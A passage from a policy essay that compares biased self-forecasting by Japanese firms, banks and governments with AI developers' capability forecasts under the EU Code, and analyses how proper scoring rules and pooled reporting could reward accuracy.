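A company listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange normally announces its profits for the past year and its forecast for the next on the same day. The forecast usually gives single figures for sales, profits and dividends. In 2012 the exchange gave companies more freedom over which items and periods to cover (Yoshii 2012, *Disclosure made more flexible, but dialog emphasized*). But the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Revision of Practical Guidance for Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts* still describes forecasting as "an established practice", and almost every company does it. Auditors don't review the forecast, but they do check the annual accounts that later show how accurate it was.

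According to *Do managers really disclose bad news early?* (Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues, 2024), companies must also revise a forecast if their estimate of sales changes by 10% or more, or their estimate of profits by 30% or more. A company that forecast profits of ¥10 billion therefore need not tell investors about a decline until it expects ¥7 billion.

Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009) found in *Management Forecasts in Japan* that companies' first forecasts of the year were systematically too high. About 80% of these first forecasts predicted a rise in profits. Managers lowered their forecasts as the year went on, so that most companies met or beat the final one.

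Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto (2022), in *Managerial discretion over initial earnings forecasts*, measured the excess in data from 1997 to 2019. The first forecast was too high by an average of 0.8% of a company's total assets, or ¥800 million for a company with assets of ¥100 billion. The median was only 0.2%. The average error in the last forecast was about zero, so a reader who saw only the last forecasts would think Japanese managers forecast very accurately.

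The gap between average and median suggests that a few companies were far too optimistic. *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses* (Hah, Kim and Cho, 2011) traced 61.6% of the overall bias to the 5.25% of companies that were avoiding a forecast loss. Those figures imply that the average bias at these companies was about 29 times as large as at the rest.

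At least some of the optimism seems deliberate. Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto found unusually few forecasts just below the previous year's profit and unusually many just above it, a pattern that honest mistakes wouldn't produce. They also used each company's accounts and share price to estimate the change in profit it should have expected. Companies that forecast more than this estimate to avoid predicting a fall tended to perform worse later. Yet investors rewarded them with higher share prices when they announced their forecasts.

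Executives also have a reason to forecast low. Otomasa, Shiiba and Shuto found in *Management Earnings Forecasts as a Performance Target in Executive Compensation Contracts* that executives received more cash pay the more profits exceeded the first forecast. First forecasts are still too high on average, so this incentive evidently does not outweigh the reward for optimism.

Companies that have made biased forecasts tend to keep making them. Kato and colleagues found that forecasts were more optimistic at companies with a history of optimism, and concluded that concern for reputation was not enough to make managers accurate. *Analysts' awareness of systematic bias in management earnings forecasts* (Ota, 2011) examined more than 36,000 forecasts from 1979 to 2005 and also found that a company's earlier errors were associated with its later bias. Investors could compare forecasts with results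 every year, but this didn't eliminate the bias.

The Japanese system obtains forecasts from companies that would probably stay silent in America, where most companies that stopped giving guidance were in trouble. But Kato and colleagues found that companies that performed worse made more optimistic forecasts, so the forecasts investors get from troubled companies are less reliable.

The duty to revise forecasts may lead managers to disclose bad news sooner. American studies have found that share prices react more to bad news in managers' forecasts than to good news, and have inferred that managers hold back bad news until it accumulates. Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues examined 18,053 observations from Japan from 2009 to 2022 and found that share prices reacted less to downward revisions than to upward ones. They concluded that Japanese managers disclose bad news early, especially after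 raising investors' hopes.

This evidence is indirect. Investors who know that first forecasts tend to be too high will expect a cut, so the share price may barely move even if managers announce the cut late. The duty to revise also does not guarantee early warning. In May 2012 Panasonic forecast a return to profit. At the end of October it forecast a loss of ¥765 billion, and its shares fell by almost a fifth.

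### Banks' forecasts of their own losses

Banks that trade on a large scale forecast their possible losses every day. The usual measure is value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. A bank whose 99% value at risk is $10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred.

Each bank calculates the figure with its own model. Under rules that the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, introduced in the 1990s, supervisors then used it to decide how much capital the bank needed to absorb trading losses:

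required capital = k × value at risk over 10 days

Banks usually calculated the 10-day figure by multiplying the daily one by √10. Under the "traffic light" system, supervisors set the multiplier k by counting "exceptions", the days in the past year on which the bank lost more than its value at risk.

| Zone | Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier k |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
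| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate bank should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, it has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. A bank that exceeds its forecast twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Supervisors therefore can't reliably tell the two banks apart, even with a year of daily forecasts.

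For years, banks seemed to overstate their risk. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied the six largest Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days. If the banks' forecasts had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them about 74 times, but this happened only twice. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%, depending on the bank.

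Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) asked a similar question about large American banks in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* In comments on the paper, Manganelli (2001) of the European Central Bank summarised the answer as "very inaccurate!" The forecasts were too cautious on average, but the losses that exceeded them came in clusters. A bank's forecasts can therefore look cautious over several years and still fail to warn of a bad month.

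*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that large banks' loss forecasts were highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that losses exceeded them too often during it. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found the same pattern at 16 American, Canadian and European banks. If the forecasts had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them about 0.63 times a quarter.

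| Period | Average exceptions per bank each quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Honest banks would also have had more exceptions in a crisis, because markets moved more than anyone's model had predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and adjusted for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was lower than usual, it had more exceptions in the following quarter. A fall of one standard deviation in capital was associated with 1.17 more exceptions, about twice the overall average of 0.54.

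A bank's models might still have got worse just as its capital ran low. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already bears much of the burden of closer supervision, so it loses less from further exceptions, but its model is unlikely to have suddenly become much worse. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Some of that difference could still reflect weaker models, since a bank with five exceptions has done worse than one with four.

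Banks can understate risk without entering a false number. Begley and colleagues found that reported risk followed past market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital, which suggests the bank chose more convenient assumptions. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that poorly capitalised banks chose less conservative modelling methods. An AI developer has similar freedom when it chooses which trend to extrapolate.

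### How one rule produces both errors

Suppose a bank's true daily value at risk is $10 million, and its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows what happens if the bank reports a figure 20% too low or too high.

| Daily figure reported | Capital required in the green zone | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of leaving the green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $76 million | 7.8 | 89% |
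| $10 million | $95 million | 2.5 | 11% |
| $12 million | $114 million | 0.7 | Less than 0.1% |

By reporting $8 million, the bank immediately saves $19 million of capital. It will probably end up in the yellow zone, but only after the exceptions have built up. With eight exceptions, the multiplier is 3.75 and the bank needs $95 million, which an honest report would have required from the start. Until then, the bank has in effect borrowed $19 million of capital without interest, and its only penalty is closer supervision. That is attractive to a bank that is short of capital and hopes to raise it more cheaply later.

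A bank with plenty of capital gains little from this. If it already holds more than $114 million for this purpose, reporting $12 million costs it almost nothing and makes trouble with its supervisor very unlikely. The same bank could therefore overstate its risk in good years and understate it in bad ones, when supervisors most need to know the true risk.

But the capital penalty can't explain all of the overstatement. An honest bank's expected penalty for unlucky exceptions is less than $2 million of extra capital, and a bank wouldn't tie up another $19 million just to avoid that. Pérignon and colleagues attributed the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to banks' underestimating how much gains in one business offset losses in another. Manganelli added that supervisors punished banks only for understating risk.

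Banks also influenced the profit and loss figures that supervisors compared with their forecasts. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions, which value at risk is not meant to cover. If a bank with a $10 million forecast lost $11 million on its trades but earned $2 million in fees, it would record a loss of $9 million and no exception. Some of the apparent overstatement of risk may therefore have come from counting fees and commissions rather than from cautious forecasting.

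### Government budget forecasts

A government can't write a budget without forecasting economic growth and tax revenue. Official statistics later show how accurate the forecast was, but a government that got it wrong may face few consequences, particularly if a different party is in office by then.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examined official forecasts from 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, especially during booms. *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), a summary of the paper by the NBER, an American economics institute, gives the average error in forecasts of the budget balance.

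| How far ahead | Average optimism, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% |
| Two years | 0.8% |
| Three years | 1.5% |

For a country with a GDP of €1 trillion, the three-year figure means a budget balance €15 billion worse than forecast. The bias in the American forecasts was larger, at around 3% of GDP three years ahead, according to a passage from Frankel's paper quoted by the Mercatus Center.

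Longer-range forecasts should be less accurate, but honest forecasters should be too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic. However, most of the data covered 1999 to 2011, and the 2008 financial crisis made many honest forecasters look too optimistic at the same time, so politics may not explain all of the bias.

Eurozone governments are harder to excuse. EU rules limit budget deficits to 3% of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, by Frankel and Schreger, reports that every year until the crisis of 2010, most eurozone countries forecast deficits below 3% even when their actual deficits were higher. The rule made the bias worse, because a government could comply on paper by predicting an improvement, without raising taxes or cutting spending.

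Such forecasts can also do lasting damage. SUERF's policy brief *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* explains that governments base their spending plans on expected revenue and can't easily cut spending when growth is lower than forecast. The forecast error then leads to a larger deficit.

Some countries have responded by giving all or part of the forecast to an independent body. In 2000 Chile gave panels of outside experts the job of estimating the long-run trends that determine how much the government can spend. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic afterwards, even in booms, and that the country ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007. This is encouraging, but Chile is only one country, and high copper prices in those years would have made most forecasts of its budget look cautious.

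Fiscal councils, independent public bodies that monitor government finances, provide a broader test. SUERF reports that every EU country except Poland had a council that either produced the economic forecast behind the budget or judged whether the government's forecast was realistic. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) found that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, but called the evidence "tentative". Many councils were new, and their powers varied widely.

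Countries also chose whether to set up a council, at least until EU law encouraged it. A government that already wanted honest budgets would have been more willing to set one up, and its forecasts might have improved anyway. Within the eurozone, the bias was smaller in countries where an independent body supplied its own forecasts, but that could have the same explanation.

Publicity may matter as much as formal powers. In a separate study, Beetsma, Busse, Germinetti and colleagues found that budgets turned out better relative to projections where the body that produced or assessed the economic forecast had high media impact. This doesn't prove that publicity caused the better results, because journalists may pay more attention to these bodies in countries that take budgets seriously.

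### How the EU requirement compares

The three systems differ in who decides the outcome, how often forecasts resolve and which error is punished. On each point, the EU Code gives a regulator less basis for judging forecasts.

| | Who decides the outcome? | How often do forecasts resolve? | Which error is costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese profits | The company, in accounts that auditors check | Every year | A gloomy first forecast, and later a missed one |
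| Bank trading losses | The bank, from its own trading results | About 250 times a year | Too low a forecast, but only after exceptions build up |
| Government budgets | Official statisticians | Every year | A forecast above the deficit limit |
| Capability forecasts under the EU Code | The developer, which also writes the threshold | Perhaps once in several years for each risk | None explicitly, but an early date invites demands for safeguards |

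The banks are the most similar to AI developers on the first point, because they supplied the results used to test their own forecasts. But trading losses are measured in money, a unit banks can't redefine, whereas developers can redefine their thresholds.

Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% chance when the real chance is 20%. Officials would need about 25 independent forecasts to detect this about as reliably as supervisors detect a bank with twice as many exceptions as it should have. A developer that makes four forecasts a year would take more than six years to produce that many, even if all were independent. Japan's experience shows that even decades of annual results may not correct a bias if the forecasters gain from it.

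The third and perhaps most important point is that forecasters in all three systems moved towards whichever number caused them the least immediate trouble, most of all when they were in difficulty. Japanese companies were most optimistic when they were performing badly, and banks understated risk when they were short of capital. The equivalent among AI developers would be a company that is close to a threshold and whose safeguards are far from ready.

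An AI developer required to forecast when its models will reach a dangerous capability would be in a similar position to a eurozone government with a deficit above 3%. Each year, it could forecast a date just late enough to avoid questions about safeguards. Eurozone governments did much the same with their deficit forecasts, even though anyone could check the results every year.

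## Can a scoring rule make honesty the best policy?

Eurozone governments faced little penalty for their bad deficit forecasts. A scoring rule penalizes inaccurate forecasts with a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a grade, which a regulator could publish or use to set a payment. A rule is "proper" if a forecaster can't expect a better grade by reporting something other than its true belief, and "strictly proper" if it expects a worse grade from any other report. Such rules have existed since the 1950s, but they are guaranteed to reward honesty only under conditions that an AI developer forecasting its own models mostly doesn't meet.

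### How the Brier score works

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a developer believes that its chance of passing a tier within 12 months is p, and reports r. It pays (1 − r)² if it passes the tier and r² if it doesn't, so it expects to pay

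p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The developer's report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. The table shows the penalties for a developer that believes its chance is 60%.

| Report | Penalty if it passes the tier | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
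| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Reporting 40% costs an extra 0.04 on average, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the report and the belief.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same developer's expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%. A developer that believed in a 10% chance would do best to report zero, and officials would never see the modest probabilities that should trigger a long security upgrade.

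*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a general recipe for proper rules, so a regulator can choose one that suits its decision. The Brier score treats all errors of the same size alike. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. Under this score, a developer that believes 10% but reports 1% adds about nine times as much to its average penalty as one that believes 55% but reports 46%. Officials who think late safeguards are nine times as bad as early ones need to know when the chance reaches 10%, so the logarithmic score may suit them better. But it gives an infinite penalty to a developer that reports 0% and is wrong, which no regulator could collect.

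### When a lower number is worth something

The proof assumes that the developer cares only about its grade. Suppose it also gains 0.2 for each unit by which it lowers its stated probability, or 0.02 for every ten percentage points. Its best report is now the one that minimises

(r − p)² + 0.2r

which is r = p − 0.1. A developer that believes 60% reports 50%. The lie adds 0.01 to its expected penalty and brings in 0.02.

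If the outside gain is b per unit and the regulator multiplies the Brier penalty by k, the developer shades its report by b/(2k). Larger penalties therefore shrink the distortion without removing it. Suppose a company saves €1 million for each percentage point it takes off its forecast, perhaps by putting off security work. To limit the shading to one point, the regulator would have to set k at €5 billion. An honest company that reported 60% and didn't pass the tier would owe €1.8 billion.

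The regulator can lower the penalty for honest forecasts by subtracting the penalty that an outsider's forecast earned on the same question. The company can't influence that amount through its report, so the rule stays proper. Dividing by the outsider's penalty is riskier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the possible improvement, are generally improper, although the benefit of gaming them may shrink as the number of forecasts grows.

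Boutilier took another approach in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), designing rules for experts with a stake in the decision that follows. The rules compensate experts for what they lose when the decision goes against them. Here the regulator would pay the developer 0.2 for each unit of higher probability, cancelling what the developer gains by reporting a lower one. The regulator would need to know the size of that gain, and if it guessed too high, it would be paying companies to exaggerate the danger.

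Even without an outside gain, a cautious company may not report its true belief. In the table, a report of 50% brings a certain penalty of 0.25, while an honest report of 60% brings a penalty of 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome. A company that dislikes uncertainty might accept the slightly higher average penalty that comes with reporting 50%.

### Scoring a whole range of dates

A Brier score for one deadline ignores everything the company said about other dates. To score a full distribution, officials can apply the Brier score to every possible deadline and add up the results:

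penalty = ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

The continuous ranked probability score is the squared difference between F(s) and H(s), integrated over all dates s. F(s) is the stated chance that the company passes the threshold by date s, and H(s) is 0 before the company passes it and 1 afterwards. The score is measured in units of time. If a company names a single date, its score is the number of months by which that date was wrong. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite average.

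METR's form asks for percentiles, and officials could score each one separately. For the 10th percentile, a proper penalty is 0.9 for each month the threshold arrives before the stated date and 0.1 for each month it arrives after. The nine-to-one ratio matches the earlier lead-time rule.

Many thresholds won't have been reached when officials want to grade the forecasts. Officials can't leave those forecasts out, because if they graded a forecast only when the company passed the threshold, every company would do best to report 100%.

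*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael et al., 2026) offers a better method, developed for medical studies that end before every patient has had the event being studied. The cut-off date is fixed in advance, and officials add up the squared gaps only up to that date. Suppose a company believes that all dates in the next 24 months are equally likely. The table compares its expected penalties for four reports.

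| Report | Full penalty | Penalty with a 12-month cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Any date in the next 24 months (honest) | 4 months | 2 months |
| The same range, moved 12 months later | 9 months | 3 months |
| Exactly 12 months from now | 6 months | 3 months |
| Any date in the next ten years | 29.6 months | 2.6 months |

Honest reporting scores best in both columns, but by a much smaller margin with the cut-off. The second and third reports tie in the last column because both give a zero chance of passing the threshold in the first 12 months, and their probabilities for later dates don't affect the score. As Jonkers and colleagues point out, a study that follows people for two years can't test a five-year probability without extrapolating.

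Early grades can also mislead. If the company hasn't passed the threshold after 12 months, the honest report has a penalty of one month, and the report with its dates moved 12 months later has none. The honest report does better on average only because its penalty is much smaller when the company passes the threshold early (3 months against 6). An official who looked at only a few years, in which no company passed the threshold, would therefore rank the company with the most reassuring forecast first.

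If the cut-off isn't fixed, the method requires that the reason observation stops be unrelated to when the event would have happened, after allowing for what the observers already know. A company that leaves the Code because it is about to pass a tier breaks this condition. The formula matters too. Jonkers and colleagues note that an earlier version of the score for unfinished cases need not be proper. In one of their simulations, some rules that recalculated their adjustments from the forecast being scored ranked the true forecast last of five.

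### How many forecasts it takes to expose shading

A proper scoring rule gives a company an incentive to be honest even in a single forecast, because reporting a probability it doesn't believe worsens its expected score. Showing that a company has been shading its forecasts is much harder, because luck affects any one score far more than honesty does.

Suppose a company believes 60% and always reports 40%. Officials could compare its scores with those that an honest 60% would have earned, perhaps because an outside forecaster said 60%. The scores differ by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.196. To have an even chance of detecting the difference, while wrongly finding one at most 5% of the time when there is none, they need about

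(1.645 × 0.196 / 0.04)² ≈ 65

independent forecasts. Officials could instead count how often the events happen and test whether the rate is above the stated 40%. This takes only about 17 forecasts, because it tests the company's number directly without also having to show that 60% is better.

| What the company does | Forecasts needed to compare scores | Forecasts needed to count events |
|---|---|---|
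| Believes 60%, reports 40% | 65 | 17 |
| Believes 60%, reports 50% | 260 | 68 |
| Believes 20%, reports 10% | 174 | 25 |

A company that forecasts four risks twice a year makes eight forecasts a year, so officials would need at least eight years to expose the first kind of shading by comparing scores, or at least two by counting events. These are lower bounds because the Code may produce new forecasts only once a year, 12-month forecasts made every six months overlap, and the outcomes for different risks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, four forecasts contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the waits grow to about 20 years for comparing scores and five for counting events.

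Pooling several companies' forecasts would give officials more data, but ranking companies by their average scores would reward them for avoiding uncertain questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if it knows that probability exactly, because it should expect answering to worsen its average. AI developers write their own tiers, so they can choose their questions. A company that sets its next tier unrealistically high can report 1% each year and have a nearly perfect score.

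### When the forecaster can change the outcome

In an early paper on scoring rules, McCarthy (1956) assumed that the forecaster could not influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most later work makes the same assumption, usually without saying so. An AI developer violates this assumption whenever it decides how fast to train.

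Under the Brier score, reporting a forecast gives a company a new stake in the outcome. A company that reports a 60% chance of passing the tier gets a penalty of 0.16 if it passes and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to hurry. A company that reports 40% has a reason to slow down.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper rules never reward a forecaster for making things worse from the regulator's point of view, and such rules do exist. In this example, the regulator could add a charge of 1 whenever a company passes a tier. The charge doesn't depend on the report, so the rule stays proper, and the company that reported 60% now pays 1.16 if it passes the tier and 0.36 if it doesn't. But the charge also gives the company a stronger reason to hide that it has passed. Shi and colleagues also found that when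 there are several forecasters, a regulator using such a rule must, in the worst case, pay more than it otherwise would by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

A forecast can also change the outcome without any further action by the forecaster. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is made. They showed that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which a different forecast gets a better expected score, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild conditions, the best forecast short of complete certainty is almost never the honest one.

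Suppose a company that reports a 10% chance of passing a tier within a year has a true chance of 10%. Each percentage point it takes off the forecast lowers the true chance by a fifth of a point, because investors become less excited and pay for fewer chips. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.09 if it reports 10%. If it reports 0%, the true chance falls to 8% and the expected penalty to 0.08. Reporting 0% gives the company its lowest expected penalty, although an 8% chance may be enough to justify starting on safeguards.

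This happens because an honest forecaster's expected penalty, p(1 − p), is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. The score therefore rewards a forecaster for making events more predictable as well as for predicting them accurately. The distortion can also go the other way. In the earlier example of a public forecast that prompts better cyber defences, publishing a forecast of 25% would lead to a 25% chance of an attack. A forecaster graded by the Brier score would instead publish 32%, and the chance of an attack would fall to 21%.

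For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a regulator can make the error as small as it likes if it knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the stakes have to vary enormously with the probability. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Forecasts spread over many dates are the most useful for planning safeguards, but they are harder to protect from this error because they have more than two outcomes.

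In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts differed from the probabilities they produced by an average of 0.10 in straight-line distance. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prediction markets come close to honest forecasts if each trader is small, since no single trader gains much by moving the outcome. A company reporting on its own models is more like a large trader, which can gain by moving the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to a similar model and found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, though only for yes-or-no questions.

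### When officials act on the forecast

A forecast can also change what officials do, so some of its claims may never be tested. Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with an energy company choosing between solar and wind.

The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert, whose pay depends on how much she improves the forecast for the chosen option, agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she reports her true belief about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting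 the solar forecast.

An AI company could do something similar with a proposed pause. Suppose officials will pause its training if this would cut the chance of passing a tier within a year by at least 30 percentage points. The company believes the chance is 60% without a pause and 20% with one, but it reports 60% and 55%. Officials decide against the pause, so they can score the company's honest 60% forecast against what happens, but they can't test the 55% because it applied only if training was paused.

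Chen and colleagues proved that a decision-maker can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Officials could follow the forecast 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time, multiplying the score by 20 in the latter cases to make up for their rarity. But a regulator could hardly decide by lottery whether to pause a company's training.

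The alternative is to ask one expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable payment can make the expert recommend what the decision-maker would prefer, without any lottery. Their result applies only to experts with no preference between the options, so it doesn't cover a company deciding whether to recommend its own pause.

### When the forecaster decides what happened

The Brier proof assumes that the forecaster can't alter the outcome, but under the Code, the company usually decides whether it has passed a tier. Suppose a company believes it has a 60% chance of passing within 12 months, but expects to delay one in three of those determinations past the deadline. The recorded event then has a 40% chance, and the Brier score rewards the company for reporting 40%. Comparing forecasts with recorded events won't reveal the delays either, because 40% of such forecasts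 will come true. This is why harsher grading didn't shorten the average delay in the earlier model of a graded forecast.

Resolution is difficult even when the forecasters have no control over the answer. Anthropic's earlier policies used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), and in May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Forecasting sites had already opened questions about when ASL-3 would arrive. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the creator of *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* was about to settle it as "yes", but held back after another user pointed out that Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the threshold. A similar Manifold question, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, had been settled as "yes" on 23 May.

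Question writers can prevent some of these disputes with careful wording. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* uses the date the model finished training, not the date Anthropic made or announced the determination. It also provides for cancellation if Anthropic adopts a policy against disclosing the answer.

Renamed tiers are harder to plan for. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers level 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only three forecasters have contributed to its estimate of October 2027. On a companion Metaculus question, two forecasters estimate August 2027 for level 4 in AI research and February 2028 for level 5. Anthropic has since dropped level 4 for AI research and kept a version of level 5. If Anthropic never reports on level 4 again, the question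 could stay open until its closing date in 2041, whatever the models can do.

Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* has the same weakness, because it depends on what Anthropic reports. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic covers ASLs in an appendix of notes. The market also shows how unreliable a thinly traded forecast can be. It gave a 50% chance of reaching the level by one date in 2028 and 48% by a later one, although the probability cannot be lower for the later date.

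A newer question from the forecasting service FutureSearch, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, is worded to allow for changes of name. FutureSearch puts the chance at 78% by 21 May 2027. A "yes" requires Anthropic to state that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, or to activate equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch decided that Anthropic's November statement to investors was not enough, because it concerned the company's overall progress and named no model. FutureSearch also warned that if Anthropic changes its terminology, the criteria might go unmet even though its models have the capabilities, so the 78% is partly a forecast of how Anthropic will describe its models.

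Public evidence may be slow to settle such questions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that judging one of Anthropic's predictions could take longer if the company doesn't release its most powerful systems. It also finds that Anthropic's statements don't make clear how likely the company thinks the prediction is, and a scoring rule can't be applied without a probability.

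Cancelling a forecast whenever a company changes the definition gives the company another way to shade its forecasts, even though it looks fair. Suppose a company believes it has a 60% chance of passing a tier, and expects to redefine the tier half the times it would otherwise have passed. Out of 100 such forecasts, officials would cancel 30 and grade 70, and the company would pass the tier in 30 of those 70. Its best report is therefore 43%, even though it believes 60%. Cancelling also breaks the condition that Jonkers and colleagues set for unfinished cases, because the reason for stopping is closely related to the event.

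### What scoring can and cannot fix

Scoring works best against vagueness. In the table of date forecasts, a company that stretched a 24-month range to ten years expected a penalty more than seven times as large. Scoring also discourages a company from copying its rivals, because a company that knows more about its own models can expect a better score by using that knowledge. Scoring can keep shading small if the stakes are large compared with what a late date is worth to the company. The regulator doesn't have to prove dishonesty for any of these effects.

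Scoring can't stop a company from choosing an easy tier, changing its definition or testing late, and larger penalties may make all three more attractive. Scoring can also reward a company for speeding up or slowing down its research to match its forecast. If the company controls the definition and decides whether it has been met, even a perfect scoring rule would only reward it for predicting its own announcement. A regulator could reduce these problems by fixing the definition when the company files its forecast and having someone else decide whether it has been met.

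## What arrangements would reward accuracy over reassurance?

In March 2026 the AI Office discussed a way to collect forecasts without singling out any company. The Office would ask every provider the same questions about twice a year, then pool and anonymise the answers. The discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up and the Office chairs. The proposal involved the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran several of the expert surveys described earlier. Signatories wanted to know how often they would have to answer and how the exercise would affect their compliance with the Code.

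The Office promised to set out an approach, but none seems to have appeared by early December. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of the July meeting, doesn't mention forecasting. Guidance on other parts of the Code has appeared. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who at a company is responsible for managing risk and includes a detailed checklist. A similar report on forecasting could explain what "reasonably foresee" means.

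Pooled answers don't seem to satisfy the Code's existing requirement for forecasts, because each company must forecast when its own models will exceed its own tiers. But a company could cite the pooled result in its justification.

### What pooling gains and loses

Pooling forecasts gives companies less reason to distort their answers. If eight companies answer and one names a date 12 months too late, the average moves by only six weeks. If the answers are anonymous, officials also can't use a company's forecast to ask why its safeguards aren't ready. But anonymity also removes the embarrassment of being wrong, so companies have less reason to put work into their answers. And the average will still be biased if all eight distort their answers in the same direction.

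Common questions would also make companies' forecasts comparable, which they are not when each company makes forecasts about its own tiers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the same problem with tests of biological risk, where companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

Pooling forecasts anonymously makes it harder to hold individual companies accountable. Suppose seven companies each see a 5% chance that their models will pass a threshold within a year, and an eighth sees a 60% chance. The average is 12% and the median is 5%, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company passes is 72%. Officials who saw only the average might be reassured, and they wouldn't know which company urgently needed a visit.

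A trusted intermediary could reduce this problem by keeping the companies' names to itself and alerting the Office when any single answer exceeds an agreed level. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. Companies would be less candid if they knew an alert was possible, but probably more candid than if every answer went to the regulator under their name.

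Competition law should not prevent any of this. The usual worry is that rivals will learn one another's plans and stop competing. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that giving sensitive information to the public or to governments, rather than to a select group of competitors, shouldn't raise such concerns. When rivals need to share information with one another, he suggests that they share only what is necessary or go through a third party or a government.

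Pooled results can still reveal information about competitors' answers when few companies respond. If three companies' answers average a 30% chance, the one that answered 10% can work out that the other two average 40%. With eight companies, it learns only that the other seven average about 33%. The Office could withhold any result with fewer than, say, five answers, and avoid questions about release dates.

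### Freezing the threshold

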